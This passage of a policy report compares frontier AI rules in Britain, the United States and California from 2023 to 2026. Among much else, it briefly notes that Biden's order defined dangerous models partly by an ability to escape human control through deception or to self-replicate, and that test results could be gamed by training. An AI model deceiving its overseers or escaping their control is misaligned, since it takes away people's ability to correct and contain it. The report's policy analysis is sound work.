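| Test results | Companies must share them with the government | Companies should tell governments and the public about risks |
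| Incidents | Not part of the proposals | Developers should report quickly; ministers are considering rules on reporting |

The compact would also take time, because Burnham will not host the G20 leaders until November 2027, four years after Bletchley. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. Even a successful agreement would bind governments rather than companies, so Britain would probably still need its own law to enforce the terms against a developer. Civil servants could be drafting that law now.

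### The fear of losing access

In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He argued that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. At the time of the interview, the government had not announced a frontier AI bill.

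The government is right that its testers depend on goodwill. Weeks earlier, the Commons business committee had listed the lack of legal powers over access to models among the gaps in Britain's defences. But Reynolds and the officials were worried about two different losses. If a company stopped selling its models in Britain, businesses and public services would lose a valuable technology. That would be a drastic step for the company too. Byrne argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in the country. A company could more easily keep selling in Britain but stop showing UK AISI its models early. It might release a model in the United States first and submit it for testing only when it was ready to sell it in Britain. The testers would then have less warning than before, even with stronger legal rights.

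The evidence of 2026 led to funding, preparations for incidents and attention from the prime minister, and it affected the debate over the cyber bill. But it did not lead to the testing law, which Labour had promised before most of this evidence existed. In 2023 Labour thought governments knew enough to impose a few simple duties without more proof. In office it first delayed those duties to write a wider bill, and later argued that Britain could not safely impose them alone.

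Further tests are unlikely to settle that last objection. As models become more capable, there is more reason to check them, but Britain would also lose more by being cut off from them. A minister who accepts Reynolds's reasoning could therefore read a more alarming letter from UK AISI next year and still decide against a law.

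## Why did the US federal government rely on testing and voluntary commitments?

American companies make most of the models that Reynolds feared losing. In 2023 the United States also had no law written for frontier AI, and President Biden responded much as Sunak did, with promises from companies and a testing institute that had no powers. Sunak argued that it was too early to legislate, but the White House asked Congress for legislation and presented its own measures as what a president could do in the meantime.

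### Promises until a law arrived

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to red-team new models for dangers ranging from help with biological weapons to bias. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training), because anyone who stole them could run the model. In addition, they would reward outsiders who found flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what each significant new model could do.

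These promises were looser than they sound. The ones about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market, which excluded GPT-4. Each company would design its own tests and choose its own outside experts. The companies agreed to work towards sharing information about risks with governments, but they did not promise to let a government test a model before release. Under the text, no one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

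A company that broke a public commitment might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). But the offence would be misleading people, not releasing a dangerous model, and the company could probably avoid it by withdrawing the commitment first.

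The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said the same day that managing the risks would take "new laws, regulations, and oversight". Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

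The US and British policies were similar, but the White House assumed from the start that voluntary measures would not be enough, while Sunak's ministers would legislate only if they lost confidence in such measures.

### What a president could order

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can put a duty on a private company only where Congress has given the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers.

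The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined by the dangerous things they might do, such as make it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. Initially, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Like the companies' promises, the duty was aimed at the next generation of models, and GPT-4 fell well below the main threshold.

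The order also covered any single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to roughly 320,000 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's calculation. At full capacity, it would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in under twelve days. Its owner had to report its location and computing power, so the government could learn about sites capable of a frontier training run even if no developer had announced one.

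The Commerce Department could change these thresholds and had to update them regularly. Biden's order fixed the duty to report and let officials revise the technical details as they learned. A statute could have done the same, which partly answers Sunak's question about how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet understand.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on certain dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication. Nothing in the reporting section required them to conduct such tests, and officials could not block a release because of the results.

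Biden overstated what the order required when he signed it on 30 October. He said companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris* (2023). He then explained that this meant telling the government about large systems and sharing independent test results, but the order did not require the tests to be independent.

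Some Republicans and industry groups objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to oversee civilian software. This objection would have been hard to answer if Biden had used the Act to license models, but it was weaker against a reporting requirement, because the Act lets the government survey industries that matter to defence. No court settled the question. The Commerce Department began with a survey of developers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

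### An order about much more than frontier models

Most of the order dealt with issues other than compute thresholds. Its eight principles covered security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international leadership. Biden told agencies to write guidance to keep landlords, federal contractors and benefits programmes from using AI to discriminate. He also asked for a report on AI's effects on the labour market, and told the government to help prevent employers from using AI to underpay their staff.

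The order covered a similar range of subjects to the EU's AI Act, but most of it bound only the government. A landlord who ignored the new guidance would not break any new law, though existing laws against housing discrimination still applied. Even within the government, the order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden could only encourage to act.

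The order did lay out a path from guidance to binding rules in one field, critical infrastructure such as power grids. Homeland Security officials had to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines for that infrastructure. Within eight months of the guidelines' completion, agencies with authority over the operators had to take steps towards making suitable parts compulsory. Sunak's government also expected voluntary work to lead to rules eventually, but it never set its officials a deadline.

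### Harris's speech in London

Vice President Kamala Harris made the American case at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the summit Sunak had organised around frontier AI. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she agreed that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks were profound threats. But she asked whether it was also "existential" for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

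In the speech, Harris announced US AISI, which would create standards for testing whether models were safe for public use. She said voluntary commitments were only a first step, because history showed that some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and democracy when nobody regulated them. She said legislation should follow quickly because the technology was moving quickly.

A week earlier, Sunak had also said that companies should not be trusted to assess their own models and that AI was improving quickly. He thought governments should therefore wait until they knew more, while Harris thought the speed of change was a reason to hurry. Like Lord Holmes the following spring, she could also point to harms that had already happened, which legislators could address without understanding future models.

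But Harris did not say what the law should require of frontier developers. She promised to work with Congress on "AI and privacy protections". Two days earlier, Biden had told Congress that he needed it to act, and the measures he named were limits on collecting personal data and a ban on advertising targeted at children. Neither asked for a law that would require developers to test frontier models or let the government stop their release. The White House was sincere when it said it was waiting for Congress, but it never clearly told Congress what law it wanted on frontier AI.

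### Raimondo's institute and the security memorandum

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was responsible for US AISI because it was part of NIST, an agency in her department. Her case for it was mainly economic. At the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, she argued that safety builds trust, trust speeds up adoption, and adoption leads to more innovation.

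If she was right, testing would be worth paying for even if Congress never passed a law. Her argument helps explain why AI companies supported the institute and why it was easier to defend than a regulator. But trust helps a company only if customers hear about the results, and it gives the company little reason to submit a model it expects to do badly. Congress also provided relatively little money, allowing up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, while Britain's taskforce had started with £100 million.

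Biden's last big step on frontier testing was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October 2024. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the think tank CSIS, notes that his executive order had required it. Much of the memorandum's nearly 40 pages concerned how the armed forces and intelligence agencies could adopt AI faster and how the country could keep its lead in chips. For testing, it made US AISI the main contact for companies developing frontier models. Other agencies would handle tests that needed secret knowledge. The National Security Agency (NSA) would test for offensive cyber capabilities, and the Department of Energy for nuclear ones.

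Biden gave US AISI 180 days to carry out preliminary tests on at least two frontier models. The Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience, at George Mason University, pointed out that even this modest target relied on companies choosing to cooperate. Biden could not set a deadline for the companies, but the target was realistic because US AISI had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August.

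### Schumer's forums and the Senate roadmap

Biden was asking for help from a divided Congress, with a Democratic Senate and a Republican House. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had announced a framework called SAFE in June 2023, before the executive order. The law firm Pillsbury described it as a blueprint for potential legislation. SAFE contained no rules, but it set goals such as security, accountability and explainability, which means that people should be able to find out why an AI system gave a particular answer.

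Schumer thought the usual committee hearings were too slow for AI and that senators first had to learn about it. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, held nine closed "Insight Forums" with more than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners. At the first, whose guests included Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Schumer asked who thought the government had to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters that everyone raised a hand. The guests could, however, have had different laws in mind.

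The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for Senate committees. Its firmest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development. After nine forums, the senators had still not settled when the law should require frontier models to be evaluated before release, and they asked the committees to work that out.

Schumer left the drafting to committees because they had the expertise and because each bill could go forward when it was ready instead of waiting for a single package. This is sensible for subjects as different as election deepfakes and copyright. When Labour later did the opposite and tied a testing duty to copyright, it delayed both. But working bill by bill succeeds only if leaders find time for the bills that committees approve. Schumer controlled the Senate's timetable, and no frontier AI bill reached a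 vote of the full Senate that year.

### Two plans for licences

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in September 2023 without waiting for the forums. It would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to get a licence from a new independent body, which could audit them. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not use the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post as a defence. The framework also covered export controls, transparency and the protection of children.

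They argued for acting broadly and soon by pointing to social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act on it before the harm was done and that he did not want to repeat the mistake. Biden made a similar comparison. It is a fair warning about delay, but it is less helpful for deciding what to require, because by 2023 legislators had years of evidence about what social media did to its users and much less about what a frontier model might do.

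In April 2024 four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a much narrower licensing framework, which dealt only with the risk that AI would help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those fields. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to know who their customers were. Developers would have to notify the government of training plans, protect their models from theft, and obtain a licence before release. The licence could limit how widely they shared the model.

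The senators left out other problems with AI, such as bias and lost jobs, though they did not deny them. They focused on extreme risks to national security because they thought these were clearly a federal responsibility and that narrow rules would slow the industry less. They left open whether a new agency or an existing department should issue the licences.

Sunak's objection that governments knew too little applies more strongly to licences than to reports. To grant a licence, an official must decide what test result is good enough, and evaluators had not agreed on a standard. Romney's group reduced that difficulty by choosing dangers the government already had experts on, but an official who knows which steps in making a nerve agent are hard may still not know how much help from a chatbot is too much.

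In December 2024 Romney and his colleagues turned their framework into a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

### Bills to make the testers permanent

Other members of Congress wanted to protect US AISI. Raimondo had founded it without a statute, so another commerce secretary could close it. In 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each sponsored a bill to establish a testing body in law. Committees approved both bills, and more than 60 companies and organisations urged Congress to enact such a law before the end of the year.

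Supporters of the two bills argued that the country needed a lasting centre for measuring AI and setting voluntary standards to stay ahead. The bills would have made testing permanent, but they would not have forced developers to submit models. That was why they had so much support, though it also limited what they could achieve. Neither bill passed despite that support.

Obernolte also chaired a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, which published its report on 17 December 2024. The members recommended that Congress go step by step, since AI was changing too fast for one Congress to settle the matter. They wanted existing regulators to take the lead in their own fields, and advised legislators to check whether a problem was new or already covered by existing law. Their approach was much closer to the British white paper than to Harris's speech. By then, just over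 two years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had held dozens of hearings on AI but had passed no law on frontier models.

### One signature

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The duty to report large training runs had lasted less than fifteen months. A later order required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken because of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025).

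Biden's officials could fairly reply that they had no better choice, because Congress had not legislated. An order that lasts fifteen months is better than nothing if the information companies report is useful. But the officials chose to put the reporting duty in the same order as everything else. Republicans promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal that order, partly because they said it imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The reporting duty was less partisan, and two Republican senators had proposed something stricter. It might have been more likely to survive in a separate order, though Trump's general hostility to regulation makes that far from certain.

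After the change of president, companies no longer had a legal duty to report to the government, but the parts of the federal approach that depended least on the order survived. The companies' 2023 promises had never been legally binding, so there was nothing to revoke. US AISI also continued, because the Commerce Department had created it separately, and it was renamed CAISI in June 2025. The following month, Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

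### Trump's version of testing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Trump wrote in the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that the country led in AI because it refused to stifle the industry with burdensome regulation, but that advanced models raised new national security questions.

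Sunak thought governments knew too little to legislate, and Biden lacked the votes. Trump favored testing without a law for a third reason, which was that he thought binding rules would make the country lose its lead. Better test results might have changed Sunak's mind, and a different Congress would have helped Biden, but neither would necessarily persuade Trump, who objected to regulation itself.

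The order directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a secret set of tests for cyber capabilities. A model that exceeds a certain level in these tests becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can let the government examine it before giving it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
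|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Above 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Above a secret level of cyber capability |
| Who applies the threshold? | Developers, from their own computing figures | The director of the NSA |
| What do developers do? | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Offer access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model |
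| Is it binding? | Yes | No |
| Which dangers do the tests concern? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and self-replication, among others | Cyberattacks |

Trump's version goes further in one respect, because officials can examine the model themselves, whereas Biden's officials would have read a company's own account of its tests. Trump's version also measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but this means developers cannot tell on their own whether a model is covered. They have to ask the government, which the order lets them do during development.

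The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could comply by giving the government only two days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to attend. The period was shortened because industry representatives argued that 90 days would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The longer review was also voluntary, so their objection suggests that companies expected refusing to be difficult in practice.

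Officials finished the detailed framework in August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the public still could not read it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It makes sense to keep cyber tests secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not obviously apply to the procedure, such as how long a review takes and who sees the results.

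The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The order also contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable. The federation proposes that NIST publish the criteria and that research centres which already do secret work for the Defense Department check the assessments. These checks would add time and expense, but they would address the worry about secrecy because the centres have facilities for classified material.

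### Who runs the testing centre?

By October 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was still part of the Commerce Department, but the White House was taking a larger role in running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Three of its senior staff were now to move to the White House and report to those officials. In November the Associated Press, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

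Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the move may only reflect the need to coordinate the several agencies that now test models. But Raimondo's argument for the institute depended on people trusting its measurements, and they have less reason to trust them if its staff answer to officials who also want American companies to release models quickly. A statute could have protected the centre from this, but Congress had still not passed one.

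The White House has meanwhile begun to ask for more than access. Its SI Force, an AI task force that Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Executive Order 14409 contains no power to require an audit, and its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Unless another law backs the deadline, it works only because companies would rather not offend the government.

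Hashim and colleagues think the administration's current approach is already de facto licensing. If they are right, Trump has used informal pressure to achieve something like what Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to achieve by law. But a company under informal pressure has no published standard to meet and cannot challenge a refusal in court. The public cannot tell what the government asked for, and the next president could drop the arrangement without revoking an order.

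### Congress in 2026

Obernolte tried again to give the testing centre a legal basis, and the House Science Committee approved his new bill in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including his, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of the eleven would have required developers of advanced AI to be open about their models, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly attributed the lack of agreement to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. Cantwell also returned to the subject in October, with a framework that gave the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing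 role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

By early December members of Congress were proposing much stronger measures. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block a dangerous model. Biden had spoken in 2023 as if he already had that power. Schiff's bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although the administration had wanted to limit what states could do.

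## Why did California's governor veto a frontier AI safety law in 2024?

While Congress was still holding hearings, California's legislature passed a bill that would have set binding rules for frontier AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024, and both houses approved it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Because critics of SB 1047 were responding to a full text, their objections are easier to check than the arguments Sunak and Harris had made about laws that nobody had written yet.

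### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was a targeted bill. It would have covered a model only if the developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and that computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that trained an existing covered model further would also have come under the law if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts could have changed only with inflation.

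The bill focused on "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did something criminal with little human oversight. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

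The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model for critical harms and when it would shut it down. It would have had to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full version on request, and put senior staff in charge of following the protocol.

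Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for much beyond training and testing.

From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. The bill would also have barred them from punishing employees or contractors who took concerns to the attorney general, even about a model that complied with the law.

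The attorney general would have enforced these rules by suing developers. If a violation caused injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum fine would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order.

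The bill was milder than the federal licences that Blumenthal and Romney proposed, because no official had to approve a model before release. A court would have judged afterwards whether a developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies building similar models.

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Zoe Lofgren, a Californian and the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Wiener to put the bill aside for further study. In a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm whether a model might cause a critical harm. She said the bill would require companies to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist.

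In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and the governments at the Seoul summit, that they would do such tests. NIST had also published detailed draft guidance in July. He thought that legislators who waited for the standards to become completely clear would never pass anything. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, added in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require companies to follow NIST's guidance. The final text only required developers to "consider" it.

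Lofgren was right about the science, but her argument, like Sunak's similar one, counts against only some of the bill's duties. It is strongest against the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because a company cannot be sure which risks a court will consider unreasonable. The companies' earlier promises don't remove that problem, since each company decides what counts as keeping its own promise. The incident reports and whistleblower protections did not depend on better tests, and Lofgren supported the whistleblower protections.

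She also thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Wiener replied that California usually passes laws one at a time, and he listed nine other AI bills that dealt with such harms. His reply answers the objection about neglect but does not show that the catastrophic risks were real, for which he relied mostly on forecasts. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon.

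Lofgren's most practical objection was about open models, whose weights anyone can download. She feared that developers would stop publishing them, because the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse and require a "kill switch" that could destroy businesses built on a model. Wiener correctly pointed out that the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but he did not fully answer the point about liability. A developer's duty of reasonable care extended to modified copies of its model, and a developer cannot stop people from removing the safeguards once the weights are public. Some developers might well have kept their weights private. Lofgren accepted that sufficiently dangerous models could justify this, but she thought the evidence so far did not.

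Other prominent Democrats joined her in opposing the bill. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Eight California House Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August to urge a veto. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes the letter as a rare intervention in state politics.

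After the veto, Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the federal government should handle the issue, and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Wiener had already warned her that Congress had passed almost no major technology law in decades. Congress passed nothing on frontier models that year, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty less than four months after the veto.

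### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) departed in part from Lofgren's case for waiting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the idea that a state should stay out of national security risks, and he thought a law for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

The governor's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Sunak wanted to delay legislation until he knew more, but the governor's objection was that the bill was too narrow, which is a reason to ask for a broader one.

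Newsom also thought the bill was too broad. Its requirements did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. To satisfy both complaints, Wiener would have had to cover small models as well as large ones and vary the duties by use. That bill would have looked more like the EU's AI Act than like SB 1047.

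The point about small models has some merit, particularly because of the $100 million minimum training cost. As training gets cheaper, dangerous models could cost less than that, and the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the cost minimum. Still, missing some dangerous models is a poor reason to leave the most capable ones unregulated.

The point about uses is weaker. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it for summarising emails. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that once companies have built unsafe systems, nobody can enforce rules about what people do with them. Britain's technology department had also acknowledged in February 2024 that regulating only uses has limits.

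Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems can do and how that is changing. He mentioned US AISI's work on guidance as an example of such evidence. But US AISI saw unreleased models only when companies agreed. By vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned down a source of the evidence he wanted, because the bill would have produced test records, audits and incident reports from every developer it covered.

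Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill in an August letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called it the bare minimum for effective regulation, so they also thought it was limited, but they took that as a reason to pass it and do more later. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release, because the threats might arrive quickly.

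Investors and many AI start-ups had campaigned against the bill. Outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced Newsom.

### The working group's report

Newsom asked senior academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead the study he wanted. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and did not support or oppose any bill.

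The group found that the evidence of serious risk had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study. Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning level for help with cyberattacks. Much of this came from the companies' own reports, and the group still called the evidence inconclusive. But it was harder to call these risks hypothetical than when Lofgren wrote her letter less than a year earlier.

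The group agreed with her that evaluation was immature, describing current methods as "nascent and ad hoc", but concluded instead that governments should adopt policies that produce evidence. It also argued that evidence isn't limited to harm that has already happened, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

The group partly supported Newsom on thresholds, since it thought no single measure was adequate for every purpose. But it also gave a reason for using compute that he had not addressed: test results come too late to trigger any duty about how to train the model.

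The group recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, security and testing. In a 2024 index, major developers had scored an average of only 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. The group also favoured whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports from developers, and legal protection for independent researchers. Companies' terms of service often forbid these researchers to test models for dangers. The group warned that disclosure is often insufficient without independent checks.

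### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety promises developers had already made.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
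| Safety plan | Publish a plan that meets a duty of reasonable care, and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Risky models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No such rule |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such rule |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
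| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Fines | A share of the cost of training | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A company writes its own safety plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the attorney general can sue a large developer that ignores its plan or makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk. That gives California more power than the White House got from the voluntary commitments of 2023.

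A year of study explains only part of the difference between the bills. The disclosure duties, incident reports and whistleblower protections closely fit the group's advice, but the lack of audits does not, because the group had stressed independent checks. The group's eight principles did not include a shutdown duty or a ban on risky releases, but the group did not argue against them. It also found that the evidence of danger had grown, which would be an odd reason to pass a weaker law.

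Newsom's objection to regulating by size explains even less. He had worried about smaller models, but SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties.

A better explanation is that SB 53 requires less of companies. They have to describe what they do about catastrophic risk, and no court has to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. That partly addresses Lofgren's concern about immature tests, since a company can publish its methods before experts agree on the best ones. It also gave the industry less to oppose. Both reasons already applied in 2024, and Newsom could have asked for a transparency law then.

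### Could Congress override California?

Lofgren considered AI safety a federal matter. Other federal politicians later went further and tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In May 2025 the House voted to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The same month, New York's governor signed a frontier AI law similar to SB 53.

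Supporters of federal pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state, and that national security is a federal responsibility. Wiener's first bill would not have applied where federal law pre-empted it. The harder question was what Congress would replace the state laws with.

In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft AI bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The national duties would have resembled some of those in SB 53, but no state could have enacted anything like SB 1047 during those three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption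 of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats disagreed over whether to compromise or hold out for sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much bigger exchange. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would override state AI laws, but would also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care was central to SB 1047, and California had dropped it to get SB 53 signed. The power to block a model goes further than anything Wiener had proposed, because his bill would have required the attorney general to persuade a court.

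The three bills under discussion in early December would instead leave stronger state laws in place. Congress had passed none of them, so California's developers still had to comply with SB 53.

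## Why did the European Union legislate early, and did its law keep up?

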